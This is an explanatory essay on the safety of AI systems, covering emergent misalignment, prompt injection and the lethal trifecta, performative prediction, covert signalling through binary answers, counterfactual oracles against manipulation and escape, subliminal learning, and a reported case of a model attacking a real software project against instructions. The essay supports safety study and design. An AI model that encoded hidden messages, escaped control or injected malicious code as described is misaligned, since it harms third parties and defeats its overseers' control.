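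Memory also makes earlier tests less reliable, even if the model's parameters never change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether agents stayed safe as they built up memories of past successes and failures. Some became less safe, and some learned to exploit shortcuts that had coincided with success before. In one simulated service job, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a test that stopped at round 50 would have missed the problem.

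Unlike parameters, the notes are usually in plain language, so the hospital can read them and delete the bad ones. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes an automated check in which a separate auditing agent looks for bias in each note the main model retrieves and attaches a warning if it finds any. The hospital could also wipe the memory after each round of hiring, but it would then lose the recruiters' corrections.

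### The ISO/IEC grid

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives safety engineers a scheme that combines the kind of AI with how a system uses it. The technical report covers safety functions, such as emergency shutdowns, which keep equipment in a safe state or return it to one.

One axis of the grid is the class of AI technology. The definitions below follow the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024):

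- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and nobody knows of other methods that would be sufficient.

The other axis is the usage level:

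- **A1:** the safety-related system uses AI while it operates, and the AI can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the safety-related system uses AI while it operates, but the AI cannot make automatic decisions. It might only run diagnostics.
- **B1:** engineers use AI only to develop the safety-related system, and the function they develop with it can make decisions automatically.
- **B2:** engineers use AI only in development, and the function cannot make automatic decisions.
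- **C:** the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act.
- **D:** the AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and control the AI's behaviour.

At Level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to any class of AI. At every other level, Class I needs only the existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no known route to acceptable risk. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during use.

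A neural network might monitor a factory press through a camera and stop it when a hand gets too close. It makes an automatic decision within a safety function, so it belongs at Level A1. ISO and IEC expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. In Class II, the factory would need extra methods to show that the press was safe, and in Class III it would have no accepted way to show this.

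A hydrogen-leak forecaster for ships is harder to classify. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents the forecaster, which is designed to help operators while a ship takes on fuel. It estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and predicts where the gas will build up. A conventional emergency shutdown stops the fuelling if the gas reaches a concentration that could burn. Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecaster to Level D because this shutdown works independently of it.

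But the forecaster is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid an emergency shutdown, so it should change how often the shutdown system has to act. ISO and IEC give such an effect as an example of Level C. A Class III model would be acceptable at Level D but not at Level C. If operators came to trust the forecasts and put off stopping a leak, the shutdown system would have to act more often, even though the system itself still worked perfectly.

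The hospital's screening system does not fit anywhere in the grid. ISO and IEC define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so an unfair rejection does not count as harm.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational safety researchers André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised a draft of the scheme. They objected that the usage levels ignore how much risk the whole system poses, and that the classes depend on existing standards rather than on features of the technology. Both points still seem to apply to the published grid. A press that can bruise a finger gets the same usage level as one that can kill. A reader also cannot learn from the class why a model is hard to assess, but could by asking whether the model changes in use or takes instructions from its input. Other chapters of TR 5469 discuss such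 features, but the features do not determine the class.

A successor, TS 22440, is still in development and will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as having the same broad scope as its predecessor, plus material on how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for the draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still knew of no finished standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

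### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model for one task can change how it behaves in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press notice for their later paper in Nature, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

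The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes also seemed not to become misaligned. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later retested the educational version with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

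Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets produced misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

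The evidence from other models is more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code twice each, using different random seeds. They compared each model with a version trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 training sets and found no clear relationship with size. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

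shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, its shift would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell by nearly seven percentage points. Each combination of model and training set had only one training run, so chance may have affected individual results.

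The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested all had well below 200 billion parameters, and none gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code. The larger shifts in these models came from other training data.

Model architecture may explain Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result. Domingues and colleagues used a common fine-tuning method that adds small adjustments to selected parts of a model. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, the adjustments did not reach the parts that pass information between words. The model may therefore have been harder to change by this method rather than more resistant to misalignment in general.

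*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment can be induced but is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The effect is therefore real in some models, but nobody can yet reliably predict when fine-tuning will cause it.

### A narrow task does not make a model narrow

The rule list and the logistic regression are narrow models, because they can only accept, reject or score an applicant. The hospital's fine-tuned language model has a narrow task, but it still contains what it learned in pre-training, its original training on a huge collection of text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal patterns linked to deception and manipulation. They traced the patterns that drove the misalignment to pre-training documents in which stories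 about villains and domination recurred. The fine-tuning seems to have drawn on patterns the model had already learned.

So a vendor who calls such a model narrow is describing how customers are meant to use it. A guarantee based only on job applications would not cover the model's responses to requests for medical advice, and it might not cover job applications after further fine-tuning.

Testing the model on a few unrelated questions may not be enough either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The equivalent test for the hospital's model would use questions that resemble job applications but ask for something else.

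This also makes the known remedies less reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misalignment when they asked the model to format its answers like code. Stopping training early may work better. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment.

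These experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually makes models malicious, because most of them used deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues used natural text written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. A hospital's past hiring decisions may be biased, but they are very different from poisonous recipes, and whether fine-tuning on them could cause broad misalignment is an open question.

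The hospital could also narrow the model by replacing the part that produces words with one that returns a single score. The model could then no longer give anybody dangerous advice, but text in an application could still push the score up or down, and the score would still depend on what the model learned in pre-training.

### When the simpler model does more harm

A model that is easy to inspect can still make more mistakes than one that is not. Suppose that in an ordinary round of hiring, the rule list wrongly rejects 80 of every 1,000 qualified nurses and the language model wrongly rejects 50, which is 30 fewer. Suppose also that the language model occasionally fails in a way the rule list cannot, for example after a bad update, and wrongly rejects 300 more. It still does less harm on average if this happens in fewer than one round in ten. The hospital can measure the ordinary error rates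 fairly easily, but the chance of the rare failure is much harder to estimate. Simple models have an advantage there because people can see more of what could go wrong.

Simpler or more specialised models are not always worse, though. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg and Samajpati, 2025) compared a specialised hiring model with several general language models. It used the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The specialised model's lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best language models. Eightfold, which owns the specialised model, produced the comparison, so independent evidence would be more convincing. The model is also not necessarily simple enough for an applicant or a regulator to inspect, even though it is specialised.

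For some tasks, no simple model is adequate. Operators have only minutes to respond to a hydrogen leak, but ordinary sensors show only how much gas is present now, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. Without a learned model, they would have no forecast in time. Flehmig and colleagues use a learned model for the forecast and leave the emergency shutdown to conventional logic, which engineers can inspect in full.

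## Inputs: where they come from and who can change them

The risk from a model's inputs depends on whether they resemble those its developers tested it on, who can write them, and whether the system's own outputs change them. The hydrogen forecaster reads sensors that engineers chose and installed, while the hospital's screening model reads whatever applicants send in.

### Inputs that differ from the test

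Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it receives in use. The school's weapon classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of weapon-free clips, averaged over the test footage. Suppose 1% of the test clips showed umbrellas, and the model flags one umbrella in 50. In a rainy month, when umbrellas appear in 30% of clips, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.66%. The model still flags one umbrella in 50, but the guard gets more than six times as many false alarms. Most statistical guarantees about a classifier hold only while such proportions stay the same.

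It can be hard to tell what has shifted, as with a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model computed a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of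 the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The two tests measured different things, so Michigan's patients may not be the only reason for the drop. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

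The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which may have made this worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. A model can score well by picking up that suspicion, but the doctor learns nothing new from an alert based on it.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

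Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four health systems had fine-tuned the new model, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

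The differences between hospitals persisted. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

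Sometimes an input has not arrived yet. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score. The accuracy figures exclude these patients. A hospital could help some of them by running blood tests faster, without changing the model.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

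### Inputs that strangers can write

Umbrellas appear in front of a camera by chance, but a person who wants to cause trouble can look for the inputs that a model handles worst. The model's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on those inputs. Such a person can at most make the weapon classifier give a wrong label, but the text they write for a language model may also work as an instruction, like the hidden text in some résumés. The software developer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in 2022.

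Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as data. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, or put labels around outside text, but these measures only make the model less likely to treat data as a command. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

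Tests of such measures can be misleading. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes how 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

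Newer models are better at resisting instructions hidden in outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a score that OpenAI reported for this kind of attack. If the score meant that the model resisted each attempt with a probability of 97.13%, independently of the others, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would also learn from the failures. This rate would therefore be poor protection for a bank account, although it would be excellent for a spam filter.

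If nobody can rely on the model to ignore a stranger's instructions, the designer can limit what happens when it follows them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Each of these is useful and fairly harmless alone, and the danger comes from having them together. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

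- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an email assistant that summarises new messages, looks things up in the inbox and sends replies. The table compares that assistant with four restricted versions. The last one, which can delete messages but not send them, is an addition to Meta's example that shows where the two rules differ.

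| Version of the assistant | All three of Willison's conditions? | Properties under Meta's rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail and sends freely | Yes | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | A stranger's message could lead it to leak private mail |
| Reads mail only from trusted senders | No | B and C | Somebody could take over a trusted sender's account |
| Sends a message only after the user approves it | No | A and B | The user might approve without reading |
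| Works in a test mailbox with nothing private in it | No | A and C | Little, but it is also of little use |
| Reads all mail and can delete it, but cannot send anything | No | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | A stranger's message could lead it to delete mail |

Willison's condition covers only data theft, not harms such as the deleted mail. He welcomed Meta's rule for covering such cases, but objected to its original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrustworthy inputs and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B could only change things that do not matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule more consistent but harder to apply, since the designer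 has to know which systems matter.

The phrase "in any one session" is another weak point. An agent with a memory might read a stranger's message in one session, save a note about it, and use the note the next day while it has access to private files. Each session could satisfy the rule even though the two together had all three properties. Willison quoted a warning about this kind of contamination in October 2025. A designer who wants to rely on the rule should treat notes based on untrustworthy text as untrustworthy too.

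Neither rule prevents ordinary mistakes or stops a misleading email from producing a misleading summary. Meta acknowledges both limits, and that some useful agents will not fit its rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Willison worries more about users who connect tools from several companies, because no company can see the combination, though each may have built its own tool carefully.

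David C recommends a related principle from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the email assistant reads a stranger's message, it should be able to do only what the stranger could already do. This is stricter than Meta's rule and has the advantage of not depending on how well the model behaves. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

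### Inputs that the system itself changes

A bank that decides a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce predictions that influence what they predict. In their theory, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that it is fixed. D(θ) is the distribution that results from acting on the predictions of a model with parameters θ (theta).

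There are then two ways for a model to be good. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_stable)

Here loss means a measure of prediction error. Retraining a stable model on its own data just returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

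θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ)

A made-up lender shows the difference. It charges a group of similar borrowers one interest rate, based on θ, the share of them that it expects to default. If it charges nothing extra for risk, 6% default. Each percentage point that it adds to its prediction raises the interest rate, and with it the true share of defaults, by 0.4 points:

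share who default = 0.06 + 0.4 × θ

The lender starts with old data, in which 6% defaulted, and retrains after each round of loans.

| Round | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% |

The predictions approach 10%, which is stable because a lender that predicts 10% sees a 10% default rate. Anyone who checks the predictions against the outcomes will find them accurate. But the interest rate the lender set causes four of those ten percentage points.

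The optimal model is quite different from the stable one. Suppose the loss is the squared error, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable point, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the lender predicted no defaults, it would charge nothing extra, 6% of borrowers would default, and the average loss would be 0.06, the lowest possible. This prediction is wrong about the default rate, but its average loss is lower because fewer people default. Squared error doesn't measure profit or borrowers' welfare, so the optimal model might still lose the lender money.

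Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- **ε** (epsilon) limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount.
- **γ** (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- **β** (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

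For the lender's squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.4, so the predictions settle. If each extra point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of defaults instead, the predictions would go from 6% to 13%, 22% and 32%, and keep rising until the lender expected everybody to default.

Repeated retraining can also make a model's predictions switch back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers avoided every road predicted to be busy, then returned once the retrained model predicted that those roads would be empty.

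When the model has only a weak effect on the data, stable and optimal models are close together. If each point of predicted risk added 0.01 points to the default rate, the lender's stable prediction would be 6.1% and its optimal one 5.6%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that the two can be far apart when the effect is stronger. It presents methods that search for the optimum directly, which work under extra assumptions about how the data respond.

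A real lender does not know the 0.4, because it sees only how many people defaulted at the rate it charged, not how many would have defaulted at another rate. The theorem's assumptions about the loss also fail for many neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory to them by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. So the condition is more useful for understanding why retraining might fail than for certifying that a particular system is safe.

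People can also respond to a model by changing their own data, as applicants do when they pad their CVs with keywords. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of the same theory, in which the people the data describes are trying to get a better result.

The sepsis model may have affected its own data too. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and take a blood sample, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used those orders to decide which patients had sepsis. A false alarm could therefore be counted as correct. The researchers thought the effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed near their historical levels and the old model had already been triggering alerts. They could not rule it out, since the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not test both models silently.

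### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Badly chosen inputs can cause disasters even in systems without AI. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with conventional flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down when data from a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high.

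That sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019. Both times, the faulty data made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer recover, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The two crashes killed 346 people.

When the sensor works, pushing the nose down lowers the measured angle, and MCAS stops. A faulty sensor can keep reporting a high angle after the nose has dropped, so MCAS keeps pushing the nose down to correct a problem that does not exist. In both cases, MCAS follows the same instruction to push the nose down when the measured angle is high.

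Besides the sensor, congressional investigators blamed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its failure to install an alert that could have warned them, and its concealment of MCAS from them. The pilots were the remaining protection against a bad reading, and Boeing had reason to doubt that they would react quickly enough. CBS News reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". During development in 2016, another employee questioned the use of a single sensor.

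The US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could fly again, according to KSL's *US House report*. If the two readings disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, but it can detect the disagreement and avoid acting on either.

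## Outputs: what they are connected to

The weapon classifier's output can be added to a film archive's search index or used to lock a school's doors, with several possible uses in between.

### From information to action

Outputs fall roughly into four levels.

| Level | What follows from the output | The weapon classifier at this level | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Somebody may read it | The archive adds the label to its index | A researcher finds a walking stick |
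| Recommendation | It proposes a decision to somebody | A screen advises the guard to raise the alarm | The guard loses a few seconds, or raises a needless alarm |
| Action after approval | Software acts once a person agrees | The guard presses a button and the doors lock | The doors lock if the guard agrees too quickly |
| Action without approval | Software acts at once | The flag itself locks the doors | The doors lock several hundred pupils in |

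After the system makes a recommendation, the guard still has to decide what to do and then do it. An approval button makes agreeing the easiest response, so mistakes can get through more easily even though a person is formally in charge.

Three other properties matter at every level:

- **Reversibility:** how fully somebody can undo the result.
- **Speed:** how soon the output takes effect, compared with the time somebody needs to notice a mistake and stop it.
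- **Reach:** how many people or machines one output affects.

The guard can reopen a locked door in seconds but cannot undo an injury to a pupil in the crush behind it. A 20-second delay before the doors lock would give the guard time to cancel a false alarm, but it would also leave the doors unlocked for those 20 seconds when a visitor is armed.

The number of places an output affects can change the risk even more. Suppose a district has 40 schools, and each school's cameras record 500 weapon-free clips a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the district gets about 20 false alarms a day. These cause about 20 needless school lockdowns if each alarm locks only the school where it happened, and about 800 if each alarm locks every school in the district.

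Because of these properties, the four levels are not a strict ranking. A thermostat acts without approval and rarely hurts anyone. A published forecast that a bank will fail is only information, but it can reach millions of customers within minutes. If enough of them withdraw their money, the forecast may come true.

### A very capable model with two possible answers

According to *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, even a far more capable model could do no more damage in the hot dog application. If that model were more intelligent than any human and had goals hostile to people, the argument would need three premises:

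1. The model can affect the world only through its answers.
2. The surrounding software passes on "hot dog" or "not hot dog" and blocks everything else.
3. No series of those answers can lead to serious harm.

If all three premises are true, the system is safe whatever the model's goals are, so nobody has to find out what they are. This is a big advantage because engineers can check a few lines of filtering code completely, but not billions of parameters. However, the code establishes only the second premise. The first also requires that the model has no network connection or other way out, and the third depends on everything outside the system.

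One objection is that many small answers can add up to a long message. Each answer carries up to one bit, the information in a coin toss, so a thousand answers carry up to a thousand bits. That is enough for about 125 characters of plain text, which could hold a password and a short instruction.

Somebody would have to decode the message, and the model would have to give a lot of wrong answers to write it. Most users can recognize a hot dog and would soon complain. If the model could get away with ten mistakes in a thousand answers, it could send information only through its choice of which ten to get wrong:

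log₂(number of ways to choose 10 answers out of 1,000) ≈ 78 bits

This leaves room for fewer than ten characters. The limit holds only if the answers are the only signal. If the software releases each answer as soon as the model finishes, the length of the delay can also carry information, so a careful designer would release answers at fixed times.

People also act on answers. The hot dog application is safe largely because little depends on whether something is a hot dog, and less because it has only two possible answers. A forager who asks whether a mushroom is edible also gets one of two answers, but a single wrong one could be fatal.

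The model's answer may also control another machine. A food factory could connect the hot dog model to a robotic blade that chops anything on the conveyor belt that is not a hot dog, including a worker's hand. The model would still have two possible answers, but the third premise would be false.

So the argument works for the application as it stands, but it does not show that every system with two outputs is safe. It would have to be redone each time somebody asked the model a new question or connected its answers to something new.

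### Restricted oracles

In AI research, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for designs that would stay safe however intelligent the oracle became. They treat the oracle as an agent that maximises a reward. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it, and that being released would bring it the highest reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle free to give any answer would always choose one that led to its release.

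A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. Longer answers are harder to make safe. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have checked the combinations, so the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

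Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before running the second oracle. This works only if the first half can be judged without the second half. Similarly, a single oracle that answers many questions needs a reward that depends only on its next answer. Otherwise, it might spread a message over many harmless answers. This rule leaves the thousand bits available but removes the oracle's reason to use them this way.

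A low-bandwidth oracle can still influence what it predicts, because people read its answers. If it predicts which share will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anybody reads it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this problem directly:

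1. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anybody will read it.
2. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everybody. An automatic process waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

For a numerical prediction, the reward could be

reward = I × −(outcome − answer)²

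where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader, because it only earns a reward when there are no readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn when its predictions were hidden, but its public predictions stayed wrong. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would have had a reason to predict 10.5 for this company, because that was the only public prediction that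 would match the resulting profit.

For the lender whose model settled on a 10% default rate, a counterfactual oracle would answer 6%, the share of borrowers who default when nobody acts on a prediction. If the lender then raised its interest rate to cover a 6% risk, 8.4% would default. The 6% answer is a poor forecast of the defaults the lender will see, but it is useful because it doesn't hide the lender's own effect on borrowers.

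The design has drawbacks. Users get no answer when the system hides it, and the automatic process must be able to judge the outcome. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users also cannot replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

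*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a variant in which the system hides answers only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for its calculations, so users would always get an answer. It also notes that people sometimes want a prediction to make itself false, as when they ask about future dangers so they can avoid them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs both assume that developers can give a system exactly the reward they intend and that the system will pursue it. Current training methods do not guarantee this. The designs are mainly meant to prevent manipulation and escape, so an honest oracle could still tell a poisoner which of two molecules is more toxic. Neither design covers the factory blade, because an answer on a list of safe answers can become unsafe when an engineer connects it to something else.

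### Outputs that another model learns from

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on the first model's traits even when it doesn't mention them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

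Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model from Google. The cat example is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues got a similar result with teachers that gave misaligned answers.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same pre-trained model, called the base model. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which also transfers other traits if both models started with the same parameters. A student with a different base model would learn the numbers without acquiring the teacher's preference for cats.

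The title of the 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by using a different fine-tuning method. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether the explanation applies to the models in which the effect was most reliable.

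The numbers are harmless to read, and a filter that searches them for references to cats finds nothing. The risk appears only when someone trains a related model on them, so a developer who plans to do that cannot rely on reading the data first to detect the risk. The result does not carry over directly to the hot dog model, because each of its labels holds only one bit, much less than a sequence of numbers, and someone would have to train a model with the same base on those labels.

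### The same model with more outputs

A model's answers in a chat window may not match what it does as an agent, which is why Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o was weak evidence.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) compares the two. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, were investigating an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. They recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation, then edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

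When asked directly, Mythos 5 needed only about four added details to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked in every sampled run, even with all 16 details. After a section was added telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm.

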